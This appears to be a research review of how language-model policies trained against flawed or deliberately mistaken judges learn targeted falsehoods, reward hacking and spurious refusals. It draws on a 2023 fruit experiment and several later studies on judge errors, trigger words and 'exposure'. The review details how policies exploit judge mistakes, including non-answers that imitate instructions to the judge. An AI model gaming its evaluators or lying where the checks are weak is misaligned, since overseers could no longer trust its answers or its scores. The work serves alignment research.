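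Real judges will follow the table's pattern less neatly. Flipped labels cover only certain kinds of wrong answer, so a judge trained on them might reject "Tuesday" as the shape of an apple. It's worth testing the actual judge with a table like this one.

### What to check before training

The experimenter should run these checks with the same prompt, output format and acceptance threshold that the judge will use in training. The first check can measure how often the judge's verdicts reflect the false belief. If half the training questions are about fruit and the judge is wrong on 80% of those, its error share across all the questions is 0.4 rather than 0.5.

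Standard benchmarks are not enough to check a judge's accuracy on untouched topics. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 ordinary SDF models on one false fact each, and the models performed about as well as the original on three standard benchmarks. But when asked whether made-up things such as the "Ondari River" were real or fictional, they gave "real" an average probability of 0.343, up from 0.008. A judge with this damage might accept invented answers on any subject. To find unwanted rejections, Yue and Vance recommend taking answers that the untrained policy gives with high agreement, scoring them with the judge, and counting the rejections for each kind of question. An overall average can hide a kind of question on which the judge rejects most answers.

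The judge should also keep the belief when the test is reworded. Wang and colleagues translated their tests into several other languages, and told the model that its training had included something false. For a judge, the most relevant test is probably a true answer with an argument attached, such as "Apples are round, as the passage clearly states". Reinforcement learning can try thousands of phrasings, and if one reliably leads the judge to accept true answers, the policy can earn its reward with them despite the planted belief.

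Questions about related facts show how far the belief extends. For each of its three implanted facts, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* uses a set of 20 other beliefs that the fact should make more likely. For square apples, these might concern whether apples roll down ramps or how they fit in packing crates. With reversed labels, the questions should instead test where the topic ends, by covering tomatoes, apple pie and Apple the company.

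The clean judge should go through the same process as the mistaken one. After SDF, the right comparison is a copy trained on similar documents that assert the truth, because training on synthetic text can change a model whatever the text claims. Højmark and colleagues paired their models this way, using matched documents that made opposite claims. For edited verdicts, the comparison is the unedited list, and for a false statement in the prompt, it is the true statement in the same place.

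The clean judge also supplies the truthfulness scores, so humans should check a sample of its verdicts. Yue and Vance used a Claude model to audit answers and had three crowd workers label each of 200 items. The workers agreed with the model on 93% of the items they could settle.

The test set should contain no near-copies of training questions. Otherwise, a policy that has memorised a false answer looks the same as one that has learned where the judge is wrong. Hofstätter and colleagues discovered such copies only after training several models. They then listed fruit questions absent from the training data, had GPT-4 expand them into full examples, grouped the results by similarity to look for duplicates, and reran their evaluations.

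Even after Yue and Vance removed exact matches from one of their datasets, 324 of the 750 test questions closely resembled a training question. Where this could affect a result, they reported the result both with and without those questions. Sutradhar and Roger removed any test fact whose cosine similarity to a training fact was above 0.85. Such a screen can still let through a question about whether apples roll when the training set asks what shape they are. That question would fairly test whether a policy has learned what follows from apples being "square", but not whether it answers falsely about fruit it has never been trained on.

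## The 2023 experiment with a judge wrong about fruit

Hofstätter and colleagues published the fruit experiment in November 2023. Five researchers ran it during AI Safety Hub Labs, a summer programme. Francis Rhys Ward, who later worked on the impossibility theorem with Friedl, supervised them. They wanted to know whether a language model would learn to lie if its judge made systematic mistakes, and whether larger models would learn this more easily. Their most capable model was GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is long out of date, so the exact scores matter less now than the pattern of results and how well the experiment's design supports it.

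### The questions

The questions about other subjects came from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. One question is how old Emma was when she moved to the US, and the passage gives her age as 8. The team used a version with shortened passages and dropped any passage longer than 128 tokens. Shortening had made a few questions impossible to answer. One is about which side of the paper a man holds his pen on, but the passage mentions only where his lantern stands. The team used GPT-3.5 to screen out such questions, and GPT-4 when GPT-3.5 gave no clear yes or no.

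Each request to GPT-4 for fruit questions included five MultiRC items to imitate and specified a batch with only true answers or only false ones. One of the resulting items pairs a passage placing cherries in the rose family with a question about which family the cherry tree belongs to. The prompt included an instruction not to name a fruit in the passage, so GPT-4 evidently didn't always comply. Naming the fruit probably helped the experiment, because a policy can target fruit questions only if it can recognise them.

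### The policies and their training

The policies were GPT-Neo models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, Llama2-7B, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose size OpenAI did not disclose. Fruit questions made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training set. The judge's labels were reversed only for fruit, so these percentages were also the intended shares of wrong labels.

Supervised fine-tuning trained the policy on the accepted answers for five epochs. The training sets ranged from 2,374 examples, none about fruit, to 2,680, all about fruit. At an error share of 25%, the set contained about 610 false answers about fruit.

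Reinforcement learning used only the passages and questions, 2,679 of them at every error share. The algorithm was PPO, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model that began at a strength of 0.05. In theory, the best policy at that strength multiplies the starting model's odds of giving a fully rewarded answer rather than an unrewarded one by e²⁰, or about 485 million. PPO then adjusted the strength to keep the policy near a target distance from the starting model. That distance was roughly enough for the policy to switch completely to answers it had originally given once in 400 tries, so the penalty left it fairly free to adopt the false answers if it could find them.

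The team describes reinforcement learning only for the open models. OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3.5-Turbo, so that model's results presumably come from supervised fine-tuning alone.

The test set had about 2,800 questions, half of them about fruit, and both judges graded every policy's answers.

### What the two judges made of the answers

On this test, a perfectly targeted policy should score 50% on truthfulness and 100% on evaluated truthfulness. Evaluated truthfulness tended to peak at an error share of 50% or 75% and fall at 100%.

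Hofstätter and colleagues expected this drop, because a policy trained only on fruit questions cannot learn that the judge still rewards true answers on other topics. At an error share of 100%, Llama2-7B answered truthfully on 14.83% of the test and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 13.32%. Even if all of those true answers were about something other than fruit, Llama2-7B would still have answered about 70% of the other questions falsely, and GPT-3.5-Turbo about 73%. Training on false answers about fruit had made both models answer most other questions falsely too, and the team concluded that lying generalises.

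The team measured how well a policy confined its falsehoods to fruit by subtracting its percentage of false answers on other questions from its percentage on fruit questions. A policy that always answers falsely or always answers truthfully scores 0, and one that answers falsely on every fruit question and truthfully on all others scores 100. Larger models scored higher. Changing the error share between 25, 50 and 75% made little difference for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama2-7B but affected the smaller models more.

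### Do larger models need fewer mistakes?

The best-known finding is that larger models need fewer judge errors to learn where the judge is wrong. As evidence, the team compares GPT-3.5-Turbo with GPT-Neo-2.7B, which was trained with reinforcement learning. GPT-Neo's evaluated truthfulness was much higher at an error share of 75% than at 25%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did about equally well at 25, 50 and 75%.

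A stronger model could plausibly learn the judge's mistake from a smaller share of errors. At an error share of 25%, a policy that ignores the mistake can still earn three quarters of the reward, so a weak model has little to gain from learning the exception. But the two models were also trained differently. GPT-Neo-2.7B had to produce false answers by chance and be rewarded for them, whereas GPT-3.5-Turbo was presumably trained on hundreds of written false answers. That alone could explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo needed a smaller share. It had also already received OpenAI's chat training, while the open models were base models, trained only to predict text.

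The measure of targeting favours larger models for a different reason. A small model that misreads 40% of ordinary questions and answers every fruit question falsely would score 100 − 40 = 60. A larger model that misreads only 10% would score 90 for the same behaviour on fruit. Both would have learned the judge's mistake perfectly, and the gap between their scores would reflect only how well they read. A fairer comparison would count only the questions that each model answers correctly when trained at an error share of 0%.

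The experiment also doesn't show how few errors a large model needs, because the smallest error share tested above zero was 25%. If GPT-3.5-Turbo did as well at 25% as at 75%, it might have done as well at 5%.

Later evidence on size is mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), for example, an 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak against a reasoning judge but started to decline much sooner than smaller policies.

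### "Are you sure?"

The team also took passages, questions and answers from the test set and added the follow-up question "Are you sure?". They restricted the model's output to "yes" or "no" by adjusting the scores of possible next words. The small models answered roughly at random, probably because they had never seen this kind of exchange in training.

GPT-3.5-Turbo behaved more systematically. With an error share of 0%, it stood by true answers and withdrew false ones. With 100%, it withdrew true answers and stood by false ones on every kind of question. At the shares in between, this reversal was more concentrated on fruit. In one example, the team showed the trained model GPT-4's answer that apples are round and asked if it was sure, and the model apologised for the confusion and said no.

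The training contained no follow-up questions, so the habit had spread from giving answers to assessing them. A model defending its falsehoods would behave this way, but so would one that simply replies with the opposite of the truth. When asked "Are you sure?", the second kind of model would say no if the answer was "round", which is true, and yes if it was "square", which is false.

### Two true examples in the prompt

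In another test, the team added two worked examples to the prompt, both with correct answers and neither about fruit. One asked how many banks a company had acquired. The other asked what calls itself Number 13, which in the passage is a mysterious hooded figure.

The examples raised truthfulness consistently, even on fruit. The largest reported effect was on Llama2-7B trained at an error share of 100%, which went from 14.83% to 47.65%. GPT-3.5-Turbo, trained at the same share, went from 13.32% to 26.55%. Just two examples undid much of the training's effect on Llama2-7B, which suggests that the model could still find the answer in the text it was given.

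There are at least two explanations for the recovery. The true answers in the examples may indicate to the model that it should answer truthfully here. Alternatively, the longer prompt may differ enough from the training prompts to weaken the trained habit. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give some reason to take the second explanation seriously in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary chat and programs with hidden security flaws. When flawed programs made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice, to 22.3% of unrelated questions when told to use a format resembling the code, and to less than 0.4% otherwise. Adding two *false* examples to the fruit prompt would help test which explanation is right. If truthfulness still rose, the change in format would be the more likely cause.

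The smaller gain for GPT-3.5-Turbo could mean that the trained habit is more persistent in larger models. The evidence for this is weak, because the experiment compared only two models and probably trained them with different methods.

### How reliable are the scores?

The team found near-copies of training questions in its first test set and replaced it, but left the training set unchanged, so the policies still saw similar fruit questions many times. The 2,680 examples at an error share of 100% therefore contained fewer than 2,680 distinct facts. This makes "larger models need fewer errors" a claim about the proportion of fruit questions in training, which is hard to convert into a number of separate mistakes.

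One member of the team checked 100 generated items with true answers and 100 with false ones. The labels were right for 95% of the true items and 98% of the false ones. But only 83% of the questions in the false group had an unambiguous answer in the passage. When the passage doesn't clearly answer the question, neither judge's verdict is much evidence about the policy.

A bigger problem is that GPT-4 wrote the fruit questions but not the others, so a policy, like the judge, could have learned to recognise GPT-4's style instead of the subject. Such a policy would have got the same targeting score, because GPT-4 also helped write the new test questions.

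The truthfulness scores also depend on the clean judge, a fine-tuned Llama2-7B. The team calls human evaluation the gold standard for truthfulness but used the clean judge for the numbers, and doesn't report either judge's accuracy. If the clean judge wrongly accepted 10% of false answers and rejected 10% of true ones, a measured truthfulness of 14.83% would correspond to a real value of about 6% by Zhou's equation. An error of this size wouldn't change the main result at 100%, but it would make small differences between models meaningless.

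It would be a worse problem if the clean judge were rejecting nonsense rather than falsehoods. An irrelevant answer to a fruit question is not true, so the clean judge should reject it, but a judge with reversed labels may accept it. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could therefore score high on targeted falsehood by answering fruit questions with gibberish. The published examples, such as "Apples are square", are clearly false claims rather than gibberish, but the most detailed ones come from GPT-3.5-Turbo, so checking the policies trained by reinforcement learning would mean reading a sample of their answers.

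### Copying false answers or discovering them

Supervised fine-tuning is a poor test of whether a policy gives false answers because they earn a higher reward. At an error share of 50%, about 1,260 of the 2,520 answers that the policy learned to reproduce were false answers about fruit that GPT-4 had already written. The judge only decided which answers went into the training set. If the judge had learned its labels perfectly, a short script that selected answers by the reversed labels would have produced the same set.

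A later experiment got a similar result without a judge. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four commercial models on 1,500 questions and answers about geography, history, science, music and films. In each training set, the 300 answers on one target subject were misleading and the rest were accurate. They tested the models on new questions and counted an answer as deceptive only if it was wrong and the original model had answered the question correctly. The rates below are averages over the five choices of target subject.

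| Model | False on the target subject | False on other subjects | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 3.0% | 61.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.8% | 4.6% | 87.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.2% | 4.9% | 53.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45.3% | 4.4% | 40.9 |

This design avoids two of the problems with the fruit experiment. GPT-4o wrote the questions on all five subjects, and each subject was the target in turn, so writing style couldn't reveal which answers should be false. Leaving out questions that the original model got wrong also largely removes the advantage that models that were better at reading had in 2023. The results support the finding that a model can confine false answers to one subject, here with only 20% of the training answers false. They don't show a clear effect of model size, since GPT-4o mini gave more false answers on the target subject than the larger GPT-4o, but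 Gemini 1.5 Flash gave fewer than the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The supervised half of the fruit experiment shows that models can imitate falsehoods selectively, a useful result but one that doesn't require a judge. Only the reinforcement learning half tests the incentive, because the only false answers in those policies' training were ones they had generated themselves. In that half, GPT-Neo-2.7B's improvement between error shares of 25% and 75% is evidence that a mistaken judge's rewards can teach a model targeted falsehoods.

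That evidence comes from weak models, which may have found the falsehoods more easily because they misread passages more often. Llama2-7B was the most capable model the team could have trained this way, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-3.5-Turbo would have learned the same thing from the reward alone.

### A rule of saying the opposite

Hofstätter and colleagues describe their policies as exploiting the judge's mistake. A simpler description is that the policies learned to say something other than the truth. At an error share of 100%, this rule needs no exceptions and earns the full reward, and it accounts for most of what the team observed:

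- The false answers spread to other subjects, because nothing in the training set limited the rule to fruit.
- GPT-3.5-Turbo reversed its replies to "Are you sure?" on every kind of question.
- Some policies changed their answer when the team changed the passage, so that it contradicted the passage both times.

The rule could also explain part of the size trend, if larger models are better at learning reversals. Experiments that put examples with swapped labels in the prompt provide some evidence for this. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), swapping more of the labels lowered the accuracy of many large models, as expected if they were following the examples, but had little effect on small ones. The exception was one dataset, where models of every size followed the swapped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also found that small models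 fail to learn swapped labels, for instance when positive reviews are labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". Neither study fine-tuned its models on the swapped labels, so the comparison with the fruit policies is loose.

The reversal is very regular, which helps explain why fine-tuning can teach it. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested whether models trained on contradictory data come to prefer the correct answers. The models failed to filter out a single coherent false rule in any of the conditions built around one, although in a separate test they did favor the truth over a simple false rule. The paper concludes that false material survives training when it has a consistent or learnable structure. Reversed labels on one subject have that kind of structure.

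A policy that follows this rule has to keep track of the truth. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found signs of this in a much newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. They fine-tuned it only on wrong answers, in separate runs on mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. It then answered new questions on the same subject wrongly, but when given a choice between a true and a false answer, it still assigned the true one a higher probability. Training only on wrong answers resembles an error share of 100%, though this experiment used no judge or reinforcement learning.

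As the mathematics answers used for training in that study became more absurd, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. This suggests that training on nothing but falsehoods may have changed the general character of the 2023 fruit policies, with false answers on other subjects as one symptom. The 2023 team measured truthfulness and replies to "Are you sure?", but neither measure can show whether the policies learned a narrow rule of reversal or changed more broadly.

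At error shares of 25 to 75%, the rule needs a condition: say the opposite if the question is about fruit. A small amount of ordinary data may be enough to teach such a condition. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes that were poisonous only when the dish contained fish, with the poisonous ones making up 10, 20 or 30% of the training set. The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but they gave some when the questions mentioned fishing or the sea. On three such questions, GPT-4o trained on the 20% mixture gave misaligned answers at rates of 1.4 to 8.7%. In their experiment with flawed programs, GPT-4o's rate on standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the training data was bad. The results of the fruit experiment also shifted somewhere between 75 and 100%, and a run at 95% would have been interesting.

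When a judge's labels are reversed, a policy that says the opposite on fruit gives the same answers as one that says what the judge believes, so truthfulness scores cannot distinguish them. Their answers would differ on questions where the judge is wrong for some other reason. For example, if the fruit judge were also wrong about Emma's age, a policy that had learned to predict the judge would repeat that mistake, but one that only reversed its answers on fruit would not.

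### No repeat with current models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the fruit experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Friedl and colleagues develop the theory without running an experiment, and call for empirical work on how honest behaviour generalises.

The most similar recent experiment that uses reinforcement learning has a different flaw in its reward. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. If the user was wrong, the model received 1 point for pointing this out and *s* points for agreeing. The value of *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5 to imitate evaluators who like agreement to different degrees.

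In the standard version of the training, the model had no information about *s*. It wrongly agreed with users 47.4% of the time before training and 47.9% afterwards. The rate barely changed because, if the values of *s* were spread evenly, agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, the same as correcting it. The fruit judge's reward, by contrast, consistently favoured false answers on a subject that the policy could recognise. The experiment by Harris and colleagues therefore doesn't show whether a current model would learn to call apples square.

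## Which of the judge's errors the trained model picks up

The judge in the fruit experiment had one large planted mistake. Judges in ordinary use make many kinds of mistake, and a policy trained on their verdicts picks up only some of them. Experiments from 2026 suggest that a policy can exploit an error only if the error follows a pattern and the policy comes across that pattern often enough during training. Even then, the resulting behaviour may not carry over to new questions.

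### Errors with no pattern

Friedl and colleagues' theoretical distinction between noisy and systematic mistakes also matters in practice. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error *random* if its probability depends on nothing about the question or the answer except possibly whether the answer is right. They call it *systematic* if its probability depends on anything else, such as the topic, a keyword, or how close a number is to the correct one. Gupta and Joshi find that this distinction resolves most of the apparent contradictions between the studies they survey.

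The earlier prediction about the quantity *J*, which is 1 minus both of the judge's error rates, comes from Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*. They treat GRPO as a contest between right and wrong answers to a single question. If *p* is the probability that the policy answers wrongly, it changes during training at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −η × (*J* / σ) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²,

where η is a constant that sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Only *J* can change the sign of this expression, which is why learning reverses below 0. Random errors that leave *J* above 0 slow the policy down but don't change where it ends up. Rad and colleagues confirmed the turning point at 0 by training a small Qwen model to write Python programs with artificially corrupted verdicts.

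In experiments, random errors by the judge often lower the trained model's scores only slightly. Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on sums of long decimal numbers. With correct verdicts, its accuracy rose from 20.6% to 85.6%. It still reached 82.2% when the judge accepted half of all wrong answers at random, and 84.1% when the judge rejected half of all right ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar result for programming. The best test score during training was 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, and 0.869 when both were 30%. It fell to 0.781 when both were 50%, where *J* is 0 and the verdicts carry no information. Most of these figures come from one run each, and a run's best score depends partly on chance.

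Other models cope less well. OLMo3-7B, on the same sums, fell from 93.5% to 80.0% when the judge rejected half of its right answers.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a different kind of error, which may be why its results seem to contradict those above. The experimenters replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model had produced. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. When half were wrong, five newer training algorithms did no better than ordinary GRPO. These errors don't share a topic or a keyword. They probably do more harm than reversed verdicts because each one rewards a specific wrong answer that the model was already likely to give.

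We can also use the equation for the fruit judge, as long as we apply it one question at a time. Suppose a quarter of the questions are about fruit and the judge reverses every verdict on those. Then *J* is −1 on the fruit questions and 1 on the rest, so the equation predicts more and more false answers about fruit and fewer about anything else. Applying it to the judge's average *J* of 0.5 would instead suggest slow progress towards the truth on every question. Rad and colleagues did not test a judge like this.

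It also predicts that false answers spread slowly at first. With *J* at −1, they spread about 127 times more slowly when the policy gives them 1% of the time than when it gives them half the time.

### When the policy can trigger the error

Egashira and colleagues also built judges that accepted any answer, right or wrong, that contained a chosen word. Qwen's accuracy stopped at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

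The difference comes from what each policy writes along with the word. The "Certainly" policy put the word at the start of an otherwise normal calculation. It soon earned full reward on nearly every answer, so training put little pressure on it to improve its arithmetic and none to make it worse. The "python" policy wrote what looked like a program, followed by an invented output. This also earned full reward, and the policy stopped doing the arithmetic.

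Egashira and colleagues averaged the advantage that a correct judge would give to the starting policy's answers containing the trigger. This *conditional advantage* is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. They then trained one model for each of 51 three-word triggers. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared from the model's answers. For example, two phrases had nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, but the starting policy used one in 12.8% of its answers and the other in 5.9%. Rewarding the common phrase left the policy with a true score of 0.02, while rewarding the rarer one left it at 0.89.

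The judge's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how well training went. One judge accepted wrong sums slightly above or below the correct one. Another accepted such errors in only one direction, so it made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but training against it went worse. The one-sided judge probably pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

The trained model may also not learn to exploit an error that the judge makes only some of the time. When the judge accepted "python" answers 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the model did not exploit the error. This is probably because a correct sum always earned the reward, so correct sums eventually earned more than "python" answers.

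False rejections had milder effects because the policy could usually find another way to give a right answer. When one judge rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving, while OLMo stayed in English and added repetitive words that confused the language detector. But if a judge rejects every answer in a subject, the policy has no such alternative and learns nothing about that subject.

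Judging errors that nobody planted can be harmless on average but concentrated in certain tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with incomplete software tests that pass some faulty programs. The share of wrongly passed programs did not grow in any of three model families, as the theory predicts for a judge that is right more often than not. However, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that an inspection before training could have identified.

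### Which error the policy finds first

If a judge has several exploitable errors, the most obvious one to worry about is the one it accepts most often. Lyu and colleagues show that this is only half of what matters. They define the *exposure* of an error as

exposure = propensity × false-positive rate,

where *propensity* is how often the starting policy produces a certain kind of wrong answer and the false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts it. Multiplied by the number of answers sampled in each training step, exposure gives the expected number of wrong answers of that kind that earn a reward.

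The runs sampled 256 answers per step. If the policy produces a pattern 1% of the time and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the judge rewards about 2.3 answers with that pattern per step (256 × 0.01 × 0.9). If the judge always accepts another pattern but the policy produces it only 0.1% of the time, the judge rewards about 0.26 per step (256 × 0.001), or about one every four steps. A test of the judge alone would rank the second pattern as the bigger problem.

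Lyu and colleagues tested this on 14 known kinds of non-answer to maths problems. Some were empty or meaningless text, some asserted that the answer was correct, and others imitated instructions to the judge. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced these on its own only 19 times in 174,760 responses, far too few for training to amplify within 300 steps.

To raise the policy's propensity to produce each kind of non-answer, the researchers first fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples. Most were the policy's own correct solutions, and about a quarter were non-answers. Each kind of non-answer made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy. A pattern that the judge often accepted could therefore be rare in one version and common in another. This separates the two parts of exposure, which are how often the policy produces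 a pattern and how often the judge accepts it.

The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs with seven judges, including three control runs without the added non-answers. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of test outputs that followed it, were wrong and fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. At least one pattern was exploited in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in only 2.

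In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues added only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two components predicted different winners. Exposure predicted the winner in all six. In four of them, the winning pattern fooled the judge less often than the other pattern did, but the policy produced it 3.6 to 5.6 times as often.

False-positive rates alone predict which patterns the model exploits almost as well as exposure does. Across the 24 runs with the original four judges, exposure separated exploited from unexploited patterns with a score of 0.974, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The false-positive rate scored 0.937, and the judge's general accuracy scored 0.379, which is below chance.

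Exposure also predicted when the policy would start exploiting a pattern. In the main runs, the policy did not come to exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded answers per step. Above that level, doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps needed. The fitted formula gives about step 120 for the pattern with 2.3 rewarded answers per step and roughly step 1,100 for the one with 0.26, although the second estimate is well outside the range of the data.

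Exposure is less useful for predicting what happens afterwards. Once one pattern appears in most of the policy's answers, another can spread only if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still produces it sometimes. In all six runs where a second pattern spread, it had a higher false-positive rate than the first. A long run may therefore end with the error the judge accepts most often, even if a different one came first.

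### Why only hard questions led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues trained on two pools of problems. The starting policy had solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. Exploitation occurred only on the hard pool, even though some patterns on the easy pool had exposures as high as 9.4, far above the level that was sufficient for exploitation on the hard one.

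Much of the explanation is in how GRPO computes the advantage. In a group of eight answers, if the judge accepts a share *q* of them, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*)).

The reinforcement for an accepted answer is about 2.47 when the judge accepts one answer in eight, and about 0.35 when it accepts seven in eight. A fake answer that earns the only reward in its group therefore gets seven times as much reinforcement as one that earns a reward along with six others.

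The real difference was smaller but in the same direction. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted 19 to 23% of answers on hard problems and 61 to 67% on easy ones, which made an accepted fake worth about 2.6 times as much on the hard problems. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

To be picked up, a pattern also has to earn more reward on average than the policy's usual answers. If the judge accepts the policy's ordinary answers 60% of the time and a fake 50% of the time, producing the fake lowers the expected reward. Lyu and colleagues account for this with a second score that multiplies propensity by the pattern's expected advantage. This score separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did (0.993), mainly because patterns on the easy pool scored low.

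### Wrong answers that stay on one question

The patterns in these runs worked on any problem, so a policy that learned one could use it on problems it had never seen. Factual mistakes don't carry over in this way, because a wrong capital for one country is no use as an answer about another.

Yue and Vance measured how much of a judge's influence carries over to new factual questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 750 questions at a time, giving a reward of 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". Across 814 runs, they compared the trained models' answers to training questions with their answers to new ones.

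The policies learned wrong answers that their judges accepted, but they memorised them individually. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the gap was 3 points.

The cleanest test used the judge that accepted wrong answers according to a hash of the text, so there was no pattern to learn. After training, this judge accepted 83 to 85% of its policy's wrong answers to training questions but 35 to 36% of those to new questions, which is the rate expected by chance. The policy had memorised wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the effect of the judge's mistakes grew mainly with the number of times each question was repeated in training. Extra training steps alone added little.

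Accurate verdicts also had little effect on answers to new questions. Policies trained with the correct answer key, or with a much stronger judge, answered only about one more new question correctly per hundred. A reward can only select among answers the policy already produces, and the judge is not used when the policy answers a new question.

### Rejections that spread to a whole kind of question

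Yue and Vance found a very different result when the judge's errors fell on one recognisable kind of question. Several judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included only twelve such questions that Llama answered correctly. One strict judge rejected eleven of those twelve answers, and the model trained on its verdicts refused to answer questions about 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, though it still named the capitals of present-day countries.

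To test whether those few verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections at a more lenient setting and changed only the verdicts on the twelve capitals. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals it had known but not trained on when all twelve were accepted (0, 1 and 13% in three models), and 90% when all twelve were rejected (79, 93 and 100% in three models). The two groups said "I don't know" to 8% and 6% of new questions overall, so a general count of refusals would not have shown the change.

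With a stricter set of copied verdicts, they also tried intermediate numbers:

| Rejected out of twelve | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four rejections among 750 questions were enough to make Llama lose most of the category. The starting point was 31%, so strictness elsewhere in the training set also has some effect.

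The deciding factor seems to be the contrast with similar questions. When Yue and Vance rejected about the same number of answers but scattered the rejections across questions, Llama refused 95% of questions about the capitals of former states, but also 60% of those about present-day states. When they rejected entire kinds of question and left capitals alone, both models kept almost all of their answers about capitals.

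A policy could also go further than the judge that trained it. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The resulting policy refused 89% and 5% respectively, which is close to a rule of refusing only former states. Depending on the judge, Llama also refused 62 to 95% of the former-state capitals that the judge would have accepted. The tendency was weaker in Qwen, which usually refused fewer former-state capitals than its judge rejected.

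The policies could usually still give the answers that training had taught them to withhold. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" during generation, the Llama models trained with that strict judge correctly named 94% of the capitals they had refused to name. Across four strict judges, the figures were 95% for Llama and 90% for Qwen, and the recovered answer was usually the one the model had given before training. Four Qwen models trained on another question set were an exception. They ended up answering "I don't know" to everything, and when forced to answer they were right only 4% of the time, compared with 26% before training.

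In Yue and Vance's data, whether the judge's errors spread to new questions depends on whether the policy can detect a pattern in them. Yue and Vance directly tested a version of the claim that false rejections spread and false acceptances don't, and found no support for it. The table compares several kinds of error by the ratio of their effect on new questions to their effect on training questions.

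| The judge's error | Share of the effect that carries over |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen by a hash | 1% |
| Rejects right answers on a random half of each kind of question | 4% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Rejects right answers because it is strict | 17–27% |
| Accepts wrong answers that all the judges accept | 26% |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 67% |
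| Rejects right answers on certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

Accepting long wrong answers is a false acceptance, and it spread well because a policy can write a long answer to any question. In one extreme case, a smaller model gave the same invented sentence in reply to 590 of 718 new questions because its judge accepted it. (The experimenters had removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model.)

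The judge's error also affects the trained model more when the judge makes it more consistently. When Yue and Vance rejected 80% of the right answers on a kind of question, refusals on new questions of that kind rose by 39 percentage points, compared with 10 points when they rejected 50%.

### Applying this to a planted belief

None of these experiments gave a judge a false factual belief and then looked for it in the policy, so applying them to the apple judge involves some guesswork. In the closest study, experimenters planted eight biases in judges that score answers against a list of criteria. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of the biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two.

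A false belief about fruit has the main property that made errors spread in Yue and Vance's runs, since the policy can recognise the topic from the question. It should also have the advantage that hard problems gave to fake answers. Questions about the shape of apples are easy, but the policy rarely gets rewarded on them because the judge rejects the answer it nearly always gives. A lone "square" in a group of eight answers therefore gets the same boost as a fake solution to a maths problem that the policy can't solve.

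The model may not pick up the judge's error if its propensity to state the falsehood is too low. Suppose half of the 256 answers in each step are about fruit, and 1% of those contain the specific falsehood that the judge believes. Even if the judge always accepts it, the model gets only 1.28 rewarded falsehoods per step on average, somewhat below 1.92, the lowest exposure at which Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation. That figure comes from one small model and one training set-up, so it shouldn't be taken as a general threshold. But if only one in a million fruit answers contains the falsehood, the model would need about 7,800 steps on average to earn its first reward. A capable model could easily finish training without ever stating the falsehood.

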